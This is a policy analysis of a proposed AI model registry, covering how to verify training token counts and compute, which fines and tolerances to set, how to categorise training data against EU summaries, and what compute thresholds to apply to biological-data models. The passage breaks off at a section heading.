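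An auditor could check the number of unique tokens by sampling. If a dataset has 10 billion documents, the auditor could draw 10,000 at random, count their tokens and multiply the average by the number of documents. Document lengths vary widely, but even if their standard deviation is twice the mean, the standard error is only 2/√10,000, or 2 percent. The estimate would fall within about 4 percent of the correct total 95 percent of the time. One document in a million is therefore enough to test a 5 percent tolerance, provided that the developer shows the auditor the whole dataset, because sampling can't reveal a source that the developer left out.

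A cloud company can confirm a customer's chip-hours, but an official also needs the utilisation to calculate the compute. Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43 percent, and the compute estimate is 13 percent higher at the top of that range than at the bottom.

A developer with its own data center has no cloud company to confirm the compute it reports. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 20 percent of its compute for training and 80 percent for serving users, when the entire facility is working on one training run. Its reported training compute would be a fifth of the correct figure. A developer could also present one large run as several unrelated smaller ones.

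Accounting for every chip would make such claims harder to sustain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that data center operators keep a register of the jobs they run, to show that most of their chip-hours went to something other than a large training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that secure hardware issue a receipt for each job, so that a developer could show that its receipts add up to the data center's full capacity. *Technical Options* also proposes logging the amount of data entering the cluster, which bears more directly on the token count.

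Electricity meters are a weaker substitute, because the energy needed for an operation varies with the number format and the data. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used measurements of A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computation a power reading could not rule out. The result was 5.9 percent of the machine's capacity, even under the most favourable assumptions, which let the inspector rerun the declared work.

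Checking entries by asking employees requires no new technology. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to check large-scale AI development: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. They expect developers could get around the technical methods until research advances substantially, but consider whistleblower programmes and interviews usable with little preparation. How well these two methods work depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are.

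Baker and colleagues consider rival states checking each other, which is much harder than a government checking a company under its own laws. A false token count is also hard to hide inside a company, since any engineer who can see the batch size and the number of steps can calculate the correct one. Legal protection for engineers who report false counts is probably the cheapest check available to a registry.

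### Repeating parts of the training

An auditor could determine the size of a training run by repeating all of it, but this would take roughly as much compute as the original run. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), auditing took 13.5 seconds for training that had taken 11 seconds. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that routinely repeated training runs would need as much compute as all the developers combined.

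One way to check an entry is proof of training data, which uses the developer's data, code and checkpoints (saved copies of the model). The developer must derive the model's starting weights and the order of the data from a hash (a kind of checksum) of the dataset, so that it can't choose them to fit a false account. The auditor then tests what each checkpoint has memorised. For a short time after training on a piece of text, a model predicts that text better than other text, so the checkpoint saved after a segment of training should show the largest improvement on that segment's data. If a segment looks suspicious, the auditor repeats that part of the training and compares the resulting weights with the developer's.

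On GPT-2, the memorisation test needed only 1 percent of the data to distinguish honestly reported segments from ones where the developer had skipped some of the declared text. The smallest omission tested was 5 percent. The test couldn't detect added data, because an auditor can't test text that the developer never disclosed. Retraining could, and it exposed a 5 percent addition of GitHub data to one of the 18 segments, which was less than 0.3 percent of the data for the whole run.

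The difficulty is choosing which segments to retrain. If a developer adds undeclared data throughout the run, retraining almost any segment will reveal it. If it adds data to only a few segments, the weights usually change by a suspiciously large amount in those segments, but the developer can hide this by leaving out as much declared data as it adds. This would hide a false entry for data categories but not for token count, because the total would still be correct. A modest addition to a few segments could escape detection.

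The tests that don't involve retraining require 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training run. For Llama 3.1 405B, this would be about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly as much as DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. The auditor also has to see the developer's data, weights and code. The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the training data in advance, so it would not cover much of today's post-training.

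*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that records training as it happens. For every step, the program stores a fingerprint of the model before and after, and a hash of the data. It signs each record and links it to the previous one, so removing a step would break the chain. It also repeats a random selection of steps. Repeating 1 percent of them detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time, at least for amounts large enough to corrupt a model's behaviour.

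An official could get the token count directly from such a record. Suppose a developer forged 900 of 18,000 steps, enough to make the count wrong by 5 percent. If a checker had a 1 percent chance of repeating each step, and repeating a forged step always exposed it, the probability of missing all 900 would be 0.99^900, or about one in 8,500.

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and recording made training take up to 19 percent longer. For a frontier developer, that could mean weeks of extra time on an expensive cluster. Recording must start when training does, so it can't be used to check existing models, and it covers only the training steps, not the generation of synthetic data. The method is secure only if the developer can't forge the recording program's behaviour, which Liu and Sharma assume but don't prove.

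### Proofs that keep the data secret

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts existing systems by what they certify. Some prove only that a particular model produced a particular output, which doesn't help to check how the model was trained. Others prove that every training step used the data and weights to which the developer had committed, and these could in principle certify an exact token count. In ZKAudit, which is one of these, the developer first commits to a dataset and a model and proves that training on that dataset produced the model, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Auditors can then request further facts about the dataset, with a proof for each answer. The token count could be one of those facts.

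Generating a zero-knowledge proof of training still takes far too long. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists proving times for earlier systems. ZKAudit needed 328 seconds for each training step of an image model with 3.5 million parameters, and Kaizen needed 882 seconds for one with 10.1 million. At Kaizen's rate, a proof covering 18,000 steps would take 184 days, for a network less than a tenth the size of the GPT-2 model that Choi and colleagues trained.

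Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by proving only how well the finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. They estimate that this would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and 512 tokens of text, based on adding up separately measured times for the main operations. Such a proof can't show how many tokens went into training, but it could be used to check a loss figure if the registry also recorded one. The developer couldn't tailor the model to the test and wouldn't have to hand over the weights. Officials would need new text for each audit, because the developer sees the text.

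### Fines and the duty to use registered models

McKernon and colleagues rely mainly on customers to make developers register. Anyone using a model that meets the registry's criteria would have to verify that it is registered, and businesses that didn't would face fines based on their turnover and how much they used the model. Officials would give each model a public identifier and its developer a digital certificate. The duty to verify could start 6 to 12 months after the registry opens, so that customers have time to learn about it. McKernon and colleagues compare this duty to the US rule that pharmacies must verify that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription before dispensing controlled drugs. They expect the duty to work best between businesses, and they consider prosecuting ordinary chatbot users a poor use of public money.

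This gives developers a strong reason to register but little reason to make their entries accurate. A customer sees the same valid identifier whether the token count is correct or wrong by half. Unless officials suspend the registration of models with false entries, accuracy depends on the direct fines.

Those fines would be a percentage of the developer's annual turnover or a fixed daily amount, depending on how serious and frequent the violations were. McKernon and colleagues don't set the percentage. Their precedents include the EU's data protection law, with a maximum of 4 percent, and the $2.3 billion that Pfizer paid in 2009 for promoting drugs for unapproved uses, which was 4.6 percent of its turnover. They use turnover because a fixed fine can't suit both a small academic team and a large laboratory. But turnover is a poor measure of what a new company can afford if it has raised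 billions of dollars and sold very little, so such a company would have to be fined the daily amount instead.

A fine deters only if the developer thinks officials might find the error. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, a fine of 4 percent would be $400 million. If officials only compare entries with one another, a 15 percent error in the token count will probably go unnoticed. If they audit the logs of one model in twenty, chosen at random, the expected fine for the same error is $20 million, which is probably more than the company could gain from it. Random audits would therefore improve accuracy more than a tighter tolerance would. Officials should also reserve turnover-based fines for knowing or reckless errors and let developers correct honest ones, since a large fine for a 6 percent discrepancy would mostly encourage developers to have lawyers fill in the form.

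### Which decisions depend on the tolerance

A literal tolerance of 100 percent would let a developer report zero tokens. The loosest rule in the table is therefore a factor of two, which means the correct count must be between half and double the reported count.

| What an official wants to know | Within 5 percent | Within 30 percent | Within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's predicted loss, if the correct count is at the upper limit | Changes by 0.001 | Changes by 0.007 | Changes by 0.017 |
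| Post-training compute, for a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP in total, 100 billion active parameters and 50 trillion reported pretraining tokens | 2.9 to 3.2 × 10^25 | 2.1 to 3.9 × 10^25 | Zero to 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Whether a model exceeds 100 trillion tokens | Unclear if it reports 95 to 105 trillion | Unclear if it reports about 77 to 143 trillion | Unclear if it reports 50 to 200 trillion |
| Whether a new version used 20 percent more data | Usually clear | Unclear | Unclear |

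Accuracy within 30 percent is enough for most purposes. An official could see that post-training used a large part of the compute, and the resulting error in predicted loss is small compared with the reduction of about 0.05 from using ten times more compute. An error of a factor of two is too large to show whether there was any post-training.

The 2024 proposal includes 100 trillion tokens among its example thresholds for registration. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens fall below that under any of these tolerances. Accuracy will matter for more models if many approach a threshold, which is likely for compute because Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

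Only the comparison between versions needs accuracy close to 5 percent. McKernon and colleagues would require a complete new entry when a version exceeds the best earlier one in its family by 20 percent in size, compute or training data. With a 5 percent tolerance, the registered figures for two versions trained on the same amount of data could differ by at most 10.5 percent, well below the 20 percent threshold. But the proposal allows 10 percent error for parameters and compute, so two versions with identical compute could appear to differ by 22 percent. Reporting errors alone could then trigger a new entry or hide the need for one. This is a better argument for 5 percent than any McKernon and colleagues offer, although a developer that counts the same way each time will make nearly the same error each time, so most of it will cancel out in the comparison.

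A registry should therefore require developers to use the same method for every version in a family and to explain any change. For tokens processed, it can keep the 5 percent tolerance and ask for three significant figures. Officials will rarely need that much accuracy, but developers can copy the number from their logs, and an entry outside the tolerance suggests poor records or a false report. For unique data, a 30 percent tolerance is more reasonable. The developers of Soofi S relied mostly on publishers' figures, and a stricter rule would have made them recount trillions of tokens for a number that would seldom change an official's decision.

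## Data categories: designing a list of data types

An accurate token count shows how much data a developer used, but not whether it consisted of novels, source code or DNA sequences. For that, McKernon and colleagues propose that developers tick the types of data they used on a list:

- text
- images, including labelled images of people
- audio, including isolated audio of human voices
- video
- genetic, biological or bioinformatics data
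- toxicity, volatility and similar properties of chemicals or biological products

The listed data types are examples, so a registry could add more. As written, the list has no "other" box, and a tick means only that the developer used some data of that type.

### Form, subject and origin

The list mixes three properties of data. Modality is its form, domain is its subject, such as medicine or law, and provenance is where it came from and how the developer obtained it. Every piece of data has all three. If a patient sends a chatbot a voice message about a rash and the developer trains on it, the recording is audio by modality, medicine by domain and user data by provenance.

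In the 2024 list, text, images, audio and video are modalities, and the biological and chemical entries are domains. The words "labeled" and "isolated" describe how someone prepared the data, which is closest to provenance, but the list otherwise omits it.

Because the entries overlap, two honest developers could report the same data differently. A genome stored as a string of letters is both text and genetic data, but a developer that thought it should choose one entry might tick only text. An official would then miss the more important fact, that the data is genetic. A registry can avoid this by asking about modality, domain and provenance separately.

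### The two European forms

The EU's *Model Documentation Form* records modality, provenance and domain separately. It has boxes for text, images, audio and video, with space to name any other modality. Six more boxes cover provenance: web crawling, publicly available datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, and data collected by other means. Domain has no boxes, so developers describe it in a paragraph of about 200 words that also covers geography and language.

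EU law also requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the required format. Providers select a size band for each modality and describe the content, then answer questions about each kind of source.

| Modality | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
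|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

The bands refer to the dataset after filtering and before training. The Commission made them very broad, and did not ask for the exact mix of sources, to protect trade secrets. The middle band for text covers a ten-thousandfold range.

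Neither European form has a box for biological or chemical data, so an official would learn about such data only if the developer mentioned it in prose. The 2024 list is better in this respect.

### What developers have ticked

Providers have had to publish summaries for new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 summaries.

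The leading developers gave almost identical answers about the size of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model in the highest band for all four modalities. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, found the same for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also gives the highest band for text and images, but marks audio and video "Not applicable". The modality boxes therefore separate only Anthropic from the other four companies, and all five are in the same text band. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts even a model with 3 billion parameters in that band.

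The main weakness of the 2024 list is that an official learns almost nothing from the ticks if nearly every frontier developer ticks text, images, audio and video. Information theory gives a rough measure of how much an official learns. If a share p of developers tick a box, the average information in an answer is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. This average falls from one bit when half of developers tick the box to 0.29 bits when 95 percent do.

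A box that only 5 percent of developers tick also averages 0.29 bits, but it is much more useful to a regulator. Each tick carries 4.3 bits and picks out one developer in twenty for a closer look. A tick in the common box carries only 0.07 bits, and the surprising answer is a blank, which usually means there is less to worry about. A list of boxes therefore works best for rare types of data, such as large collections of genomes, and worst for the modalities at the top of the 2024 list.

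Some developers also changed the units. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) combines images and video in one row called "Perception" and gives every size in tokens, with more than 10 trillion for audio alone. That would be at least 56 million hours of sound at one of the encoding rates in the earlier audio example, and at least 4.6 million hours at the other. The content descriptions don't help, because Meta gave the same one for all three rows.

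More precise answers are possible. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports 17 trillion text tokens for its Apertus 1.5 models, names the tokenizer used to count them, and lists the main datasets with their licences. However, the institute had no secrets to protect, because Apertus uses only public data.

### Six hard cases

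**Source code** is a form of text, but its subject matter makes it a separate domain. The Commission gives it as an example of text, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) puts it in the text row. On the 2024 list, a model trained mostly on code and a model trained mostly on novels would therefore have identical entries. The difference matters because the skills needed to write code are close to those needed to find flaws in it. McKernon and colleagues name cyberwarfare among the powerful capabilities that should trigger a new registry entry, but their data list has no corresponding category.

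OpenAI and Anthropic reported transcripts of videos differently. OpenAI ticked audio and video for GPT-6 Astra, although it used that material partly through transcripts, captions and metadata. Anthropic also used the output of speech-to-text models, but counted it as synthetic data and marked audio as not applicable. Both answers are defensible, because the template doesn't specify whether modality means the form of the original or the form the model received. A registry should define it as the form the model received, because a model can't learn from transcripts how anyone's voice sounds.

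**Screen recordings** show a person using a computer, often with a log of clicks and keystrokes. The material is video if the developer keeps 30 frames a second, but images and some text if it keeps one screenshot per click. An official would want to know that the data can teach a model to operate a computer, but couldn't tell that from any of these labels.

**Robot actions** include motor commands, joint angles and readings from force sensors. A developer would enter them in the "Other" row of the EU template, naming the modality and choosing a unit. With the 2024 list, a developer that trained a robot on camera footage and motor commands could record only the footage. It is not yet clear how Google would record robot actions, because four of its Gemini Robotics models are among the 46 models whose summaries the AI Accountability Lab considers mandatory but couldn't find.

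**User conversations** are usually text, so a registry can identify them only by asking where the data came from. The EU template has separate questions about users' interactions with the model and data from the company's other products. Anthropic answered yes to both. OpenAI answered no to the first and yes to the second, then explained that it may train on interactions with ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI may have answered no to the first because GPT-6 Astra had no users before its release, so its training data couldn't have included conversations with it. An official who compared only the answers to the first question would wrongly conclude that Anthropic trains on chats and OpenAI doesn't. A registry should have one question that covers conversations with any of the company's AI products.

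**Synthetic text** looks like any other text, so developers don't always know that they have it. The EU template covers synthetic data that the provider made or commissioned, but not the use of AI to clean or enrich existing data, for example by writing captions for images. It also leaves out text that other people generated with AI and posted online. Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens without using synthetic data from language models, and also tried to remove AI-written material from the data it collected. A developer that didn't do this filtering could have far more AI-written text in its dataset and still truthfully report that it had created none. The registry should have one field for the amount of synthetic data a developer generated or commissioned, which the developer can count, and another for whether it filtered AI-written text out of the data it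 collected.

### Shares, bands and minimum amounts

A registry could ask what share of the data belongs to each type. Developers decide on the mix before training, so they have the numbers, but the registry needs to specify whether it wants shares of unique tokens or of tokens processed. Suppose code makes up 10 percent of the unique tokens, and the developer trains on it three times and on everything else once. Code is then 25 percent of the tokens processed. The share of tokens processed is more useful to an official because it reflects what the training emphasised.

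Shares are unreliable for comparing modalities because they depend on how the data is tokenized. In the earlier example of a developer with 10 trillion text tokens and a billion images, the images are 9 percent of all tokens with larger patches and 29 percent with smaller ones. Shares are reliable only within one modality, such as the share of text that is code. *Synthetic pretraining tracker* (Tramel, 2026) already tracks synthetic data this way, with a column for the synthetic percentage of each model's training tokens, although some entries are "undisclosed".

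A small share of the training data can also be a large amount. One percent of 30 trillion tokens is 300 billion, as many as GPT-3 processed in training. For data that could be dangerous, the registry should require developers to report the number of tokens.

Narrower size bands would distinguish models that the EU template puts together. With boundaries at 10, 30 and 100 trillion tokens, each about three times the last, Kimi K2 (15.5 trillion) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (33 trillion) would fall in different bands. The highest band for audio and video needs splitting too. According to *April 2026 frontier model wave review* (alckasoc, 2026), Alibaba trained Qwen3.5-Omni on more than 100 million hours of audio-visual content, a hundred times the lower limit of that band.

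Another remedy is to let developers leave a box blank if they used less than some minimum amount of that data type, so that one podcast in a web crawl doesn't count as audio training. The EU template has a similar rule, under which a provider must name a public dataset if it exceeds 3 percent of all the public data used for that modality, and can't split a dataset to stay below the limit. This keeps the list to 33 datasets at most per modality, but a developer that drew equally on 40 sources would not have to name any of them. For data types, a fixed minimum, such as 10,000 hours of audio, is better than a percentage because it doesn't rise as datasets grow.

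| Remedy | What an official would learn | Work for the developer | Room for dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower size bands | The rough amount of each modality | Little | Little, if the registry fixes the units |
| Shares within text | How far training emphasised code or synthetic data | Little, if the dataset is well catalogued | Some, over what counts as code |
| Shares across modalities | Very little | Little | A lot, because the result depends on the encoder |
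| Minimum amounts | Whether a type of data played a substantial part | Some, for models near the minimum | Some, for models near the minimum |
| High-concern subcategories | Which models to examine for a particular misuse | Potentially a lot, if the developer must search its data | A lot, unless the definitions are precise |

The first remedy becomes unnecessary if the registry asks for the amount of unique data in bytes, images and hours, since a developer that used no audio would enter zero. These amounts would replace the modality boxes. Bands would still be useful for any information the government decided to publish.

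### What the subcategories are for

Developers use labelled images of people to train face recognition networks. A network learns from many photographs of each person, with labels showing which ones belong together, until it can match new photographs of the same face. An image generator can also learn what a particular politician looks like from photographs labelled with names. McKernon and colleagues include deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people, among the capabilities that should trigger a new entry.

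The word "labelled" is both too broad and too narrow for this purpose. A caption such as "a man on a bicycle" is a label, so almost any collection of captioned images would qualify, even if the captions identified nobody. But Meta says it trains its AI mostly on unlabelled data, and a company that does this might leave the box blank even if names appeared in the text around its photographs. A better entry would be "images linked to a person's name or another identifier", with a minimum number of images.

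Isolated voice recordings, in which one person speaks with little background noise, are useful for cloning voices because they make it easier for a model to learn what distinguishes one voice from another. After training on many speakers, the model may be able to copy a new voice from a short sample, even if that voice was not in the training data. A ticked box for this data type can therefore indicate a general capability, but not who is at risk from it.

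The same recordings also have harmless uses. Apertus 1.5's audio data includes Common Voice, a collection of volunteers reading sentences aloud, and several other datasets made for speech recognition. The institute would have to tick the voice box even if its models could only take audio as input. An official can tell the two cases apart by checking the output modalities, which the 2024 proposal records under architecture. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, for example, as a text-output model, and such a model can't speak in anyone's voice. If a model was trained on single-speaker recordings and can produce audio, the official has good reason to ask the developer about safeguards against cloning.

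The output field has to describe a single model. Google's summary covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, including an image generator and several versions of Flash, so it doesn't show which data went into which model. A registry that groups models into families should require separate answers for models with different outputs.

Biological and chemical data have the clearest link to severe harm, and the next section covers them.

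### Sources and copyright

McKernon and colleagues left out sources and copyright status partly because they expected developers to resist. That reason is weaker than it was in 2024, since European law now requires most of the same companies to report on their sources. The law has already changed what some of them disclose. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company's help page, "We do not communicate on our training datasets", but Mistral has since published training data summaries for several models.

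Providers still resist disclosure, but now they do it by giving vague answers. The EU template asks them to list the top 10 percent of the domains they crawled, by amount of content taken. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that no provider had named the specific sites it crawled. OpenAI's September summary for GPT-6 Astra also gives only types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources.

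Free-text fields make descriptions of training data hard to compare consistently. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found this problem with the narrative format when scoring five early summaries against 242 criteria. Where the template asks about public data, Microsoft's document for Phi-4 stated that the company follows the relevant laws on personal information.

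Boxes for sources would be easier to compare, and *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* (Maynard) argues that they reveal more than the size bands. That holds across the full set of developers studied, which includes Hugging Face, whose SmolLM3 used only public and synthetic data, and Bria, which trained an image model only on licensed images. But Meta, xAI and OpenAI each answered yes to all six kinds of source: public, licensed, private third-party, crawled, user and synthetic. Anthropic gave the same six answers for Claude Opus 5. A registry limited to frontier models would therefore have the same problem with source boxes as with modality boxes. The boxes also wouldn't show how much data came from each source, since a developer that licensed nearly all its data and one that licensed a single archive would both tick "licensed".

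Ranking the sources would give more information than ticking them on a list, without disclosing the exact mix. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* does this for user data by asking for the five largest sources by volume. Anthropic scored zero on that question, but developers might disclose more if the law required them to answer.

Copyright status is a poor field for a registry. In most countries copyright applies automatically when someone writes a text, so any large web crawl contains protected works and every frontier developer would have to tick a box for copyrighted data. Whether training on those works was lawful depends on licences, legal exceptions and the country. A developer can't settle that question on a form, but it can report relevant facts, such as whether it bought a licence or crawled a site. The provenance boxes already record these.

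The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the public summaries should help rightsholders judge what content a company used and whether it respected the conditions for text and data mining. Rightsholders couldn't use a confidential registry this way because they couldn't read it. Officials responsible for AI safety would seldom act differently if they knew which publisher had licensed its archive. Recording such details would therefore add to the developer's work and legal exposure for little benefit, unless the government also gave copyright or privacy regulators access. That choice belongs with the wider dispute over publishing data details.

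Provenance boxes are still worth including because two of them matter for safety. Synthetic data can pass on skills from a stronger model, and training data with a large share of user conversations may contain people's private information. For each of these two categories, developers should report the share of text tokens processed.

### A revised list

| Question | What the developer would report |
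|---|---|
| What form did the data have when the model received it? | Bytes of text; number of images; hours of audio and of video; any other form, with its amount and unit |
| What was it about? | Share of text that is code; amounts of biological and chemical data; hours of recorded computer use and robot operation |
| Does it identify people or isolate their voices? | Images linked to a name or identifier, and hours of single-speaker recordings, each above a minimum |
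| Where did it come from? | The six provenance boxes from the EU form; shares of text from AI models and from user conversations |

A company that operates in Europe could copy the six provenance boxes from a form it has already filled in. The unique-data entry already requires the amounts by modality, so developers wouldn't have to count them again. Most of the new work would be in the middle two rows, where a developer has to know what its data contains. As in an audit of unique tokens, a random sample would usually be enough. If 10 percent of 10,000 equally long pieces of text were code, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points. Sampling doesn't work for rare material, though. If one document in a million contained relevant biological data, a sample of 10,000 would contain none of it 99 percent of the time, and the developer would have to search the whole dataset or rely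 on what it knew about its sources.

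## Biological and chemical data as a category of their own

A developer may have to search its whole dataset for biological material because a model trained on such material can be hazardous even when it is too small to meet any general compute threshold. McKernon and colleagues note that specialised models can have high-risk capabilities while being much smaller than general ones. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* describes AI systems built from biological data to support research and engineering. These include AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and design tools, which could help someone create a new virus.

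Most biological AI models are small. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (February 2026) catalogued 1,196 models released since September 2024. Compute estimates, where available, ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, so even the largest biological models used about a hundredth of the compute of a frontier model. Epoch AI thinks progress depends more on the supply and quality of data than on compute. It found documented safeguards for 95 percent of frontier language models but only 1.4 percent of the other models.

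The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that large biological models still struggle to predict the effects of mutations in viruses, and that purpose-built tools outperform them on specific tasks. This is reassuring about the large models, but it makes compute an even poorer guide to which tools deserve attention.

### Sequences, structures and measurements

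Biological data comes in three main forms. A sequence is a string of letters representing the units of a molecule in order, with four kinds of nucleotide in DNA and RNA and 20 kinds of amino acid in proteins. A structure records the position of each part of a molecule in three dimensions. Functional data records what a molecule or organism does in the laboratory. In a deep mutational scan, for example, researchers make thousands of variants of one protein and measure how well each works. Chemical data pairs the structure of a compound with measured properties, such as its toxicity.

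Sequences are by far the most plentiful type of biological data. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimates that public databases hold more than 7 billion distinct protein sequences, but only about 213,000 experimentally determined structures. AI systems have predicted hundreds of millions more structures. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models*, a 2026 summary of work by the US National Academies, says that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

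A registry should limit its category for biological and chemical data to sequences, structures and measurements, and count prose about these subjects as text. A language model trained on a virology textbook can answer a student's questions about how viruses enter cells. A model trained only on protein sequences can't answer questions, but it can estimate whether a protein will still work after a change that no textbook mentions. The 2024 list's box for "genetic, biological, or bioinformatics data" doesn't separate these two kinds of training data. A textbook is arguably biological data, so every developer that crawls the web would have to tick the box.

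### A lower threshold and the word "primarily"

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". The reports had to cover training plans, protection of the model's weights and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a later order renewed another of the Biden order's biosecurity provisions, which covered the synthetic DNA that federally funded scientists buy.

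The European Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI is slipping through Europe's AI law for now* points out that the output requirement seems to exclude biological models, including some that are over the compute threshold.

Few biological models reach 10^23 FLOP. The largest with published figures is Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, NVIDIA and several universities. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, gives all the figures below except the compute for the smaller Evo 2, which is calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

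| Model | Data | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Multiple of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 | DNA | 7 billion | 300 billion | 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.13 |
| Evo 2, smaller version | DNA | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.0 |
| xTrimo | Proteins | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 98 billion | 771 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP | 11 |
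| Evo 2, full version | DNA | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP | 22 |

The smaller Evo 2 is almost exactly on the 10^23 FLOP threshold, so a 10 percent error could put it on either side. Evo 1 is well below the threshold, but its developers have used it to create working genes that don't exist in nature, as they report in *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*. They also used a version with 50 percent more training, which would still have taken only about a fifth of the threshold compute. Evo 1 was trained on the DNA of microbes, and designing a gene is far short of designing a pathogen, but some biological design is clearly possible below 10^23 FLOP.

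The word "primarily" leaves a larger gap. Suppose a developer trains a general model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and spends 1 percent of it on biological sequences. The biological training would use 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is five times the special threshold and nearly half of what the largest ESM3 used. The developer would still not have to report the model, because its total compute is below the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP and its training data is not primarily biological.

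Epoch AI identified this gap in its analysis of the order, using the example of Galactica, a language model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP on a mixture that included large protein and gene databases. Because most of the mixture was text, Galactica probably fell outside the order. Epoch AI adds that training a model with 10^25 FLOP typically takes about ten trillion tokens, which could include every known protein sequence and still consist mostly of other data.

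Dropping "primarily" would close the gap. The test would then be whether a developer used more than 10^23 FLOP on biological sequences, however much it used on other data. A model wouldn't cross that threshold just because a web crawl picked up a few genomes. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, trained with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, would cross it only if slightly more than 1 percent of its pretraining tokens were biological. That is about 340 billion tokens, an amount few developers would include by accident.

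The order is also limited by the word "sequence", which excludes models trained mainly on structures or laboratory measurements, although measurements of what viruses do may be the most sensitive biological data. These datasets are also tiny. One collection of 16 mutational scans of human viruses has 156,178 measurements. If each came with a sequence of 500 amino acids, the whole collection would be about 78 million tokens, too few to affect whether a model crosses any compute threshold.

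*AI and biosecurity* (2024), an article in *Science*, proposed two tests that partly address this. The first covers models trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large compute, for example more than 10^26 operations. The second covers models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that is not widely accessible. Evo 2 would fall outside both, since it used far less than 10^26 FLOP and its data is public. This is a flaw if the excluded models can do harm, which can't be determined from their compute or the public availability of their data.

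### Extending the threshold to other fields

McKernon and colleagues apply the 10^23 threshold to five fields: nuclear and radiological technology; chemical weapons or the effects of chemicals on humans; biological sequences, weapons and design tools; cybersecurity; and autonomous replication and self-improvement. A model over the threshold qualifies if its developer trained it primarily on data "relating to" one of these fields, or if someone has shown that it makes the field easier to enter.

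The rule works better for biology than for the other fields because a DNA sequence is easy to recognise. Deciding which data relates to cybersecurity is much harder. StarCoder 2, an open model for writing software, took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train, mostly on source code. If code counts as related to cyberattacks, developers have to register StarCoder 2 and almost every other serious coding model. If only writing about attacks counts, the rule covers almost nothing. Autonomous replication has no characteristic data, since a model would use ordinary programming skills. For these two fields, the registry has to rely on the demonstrated-ability test, which depends on evaluations that McKernon and colleagues themselves consider immature.

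### One nucleotide or six

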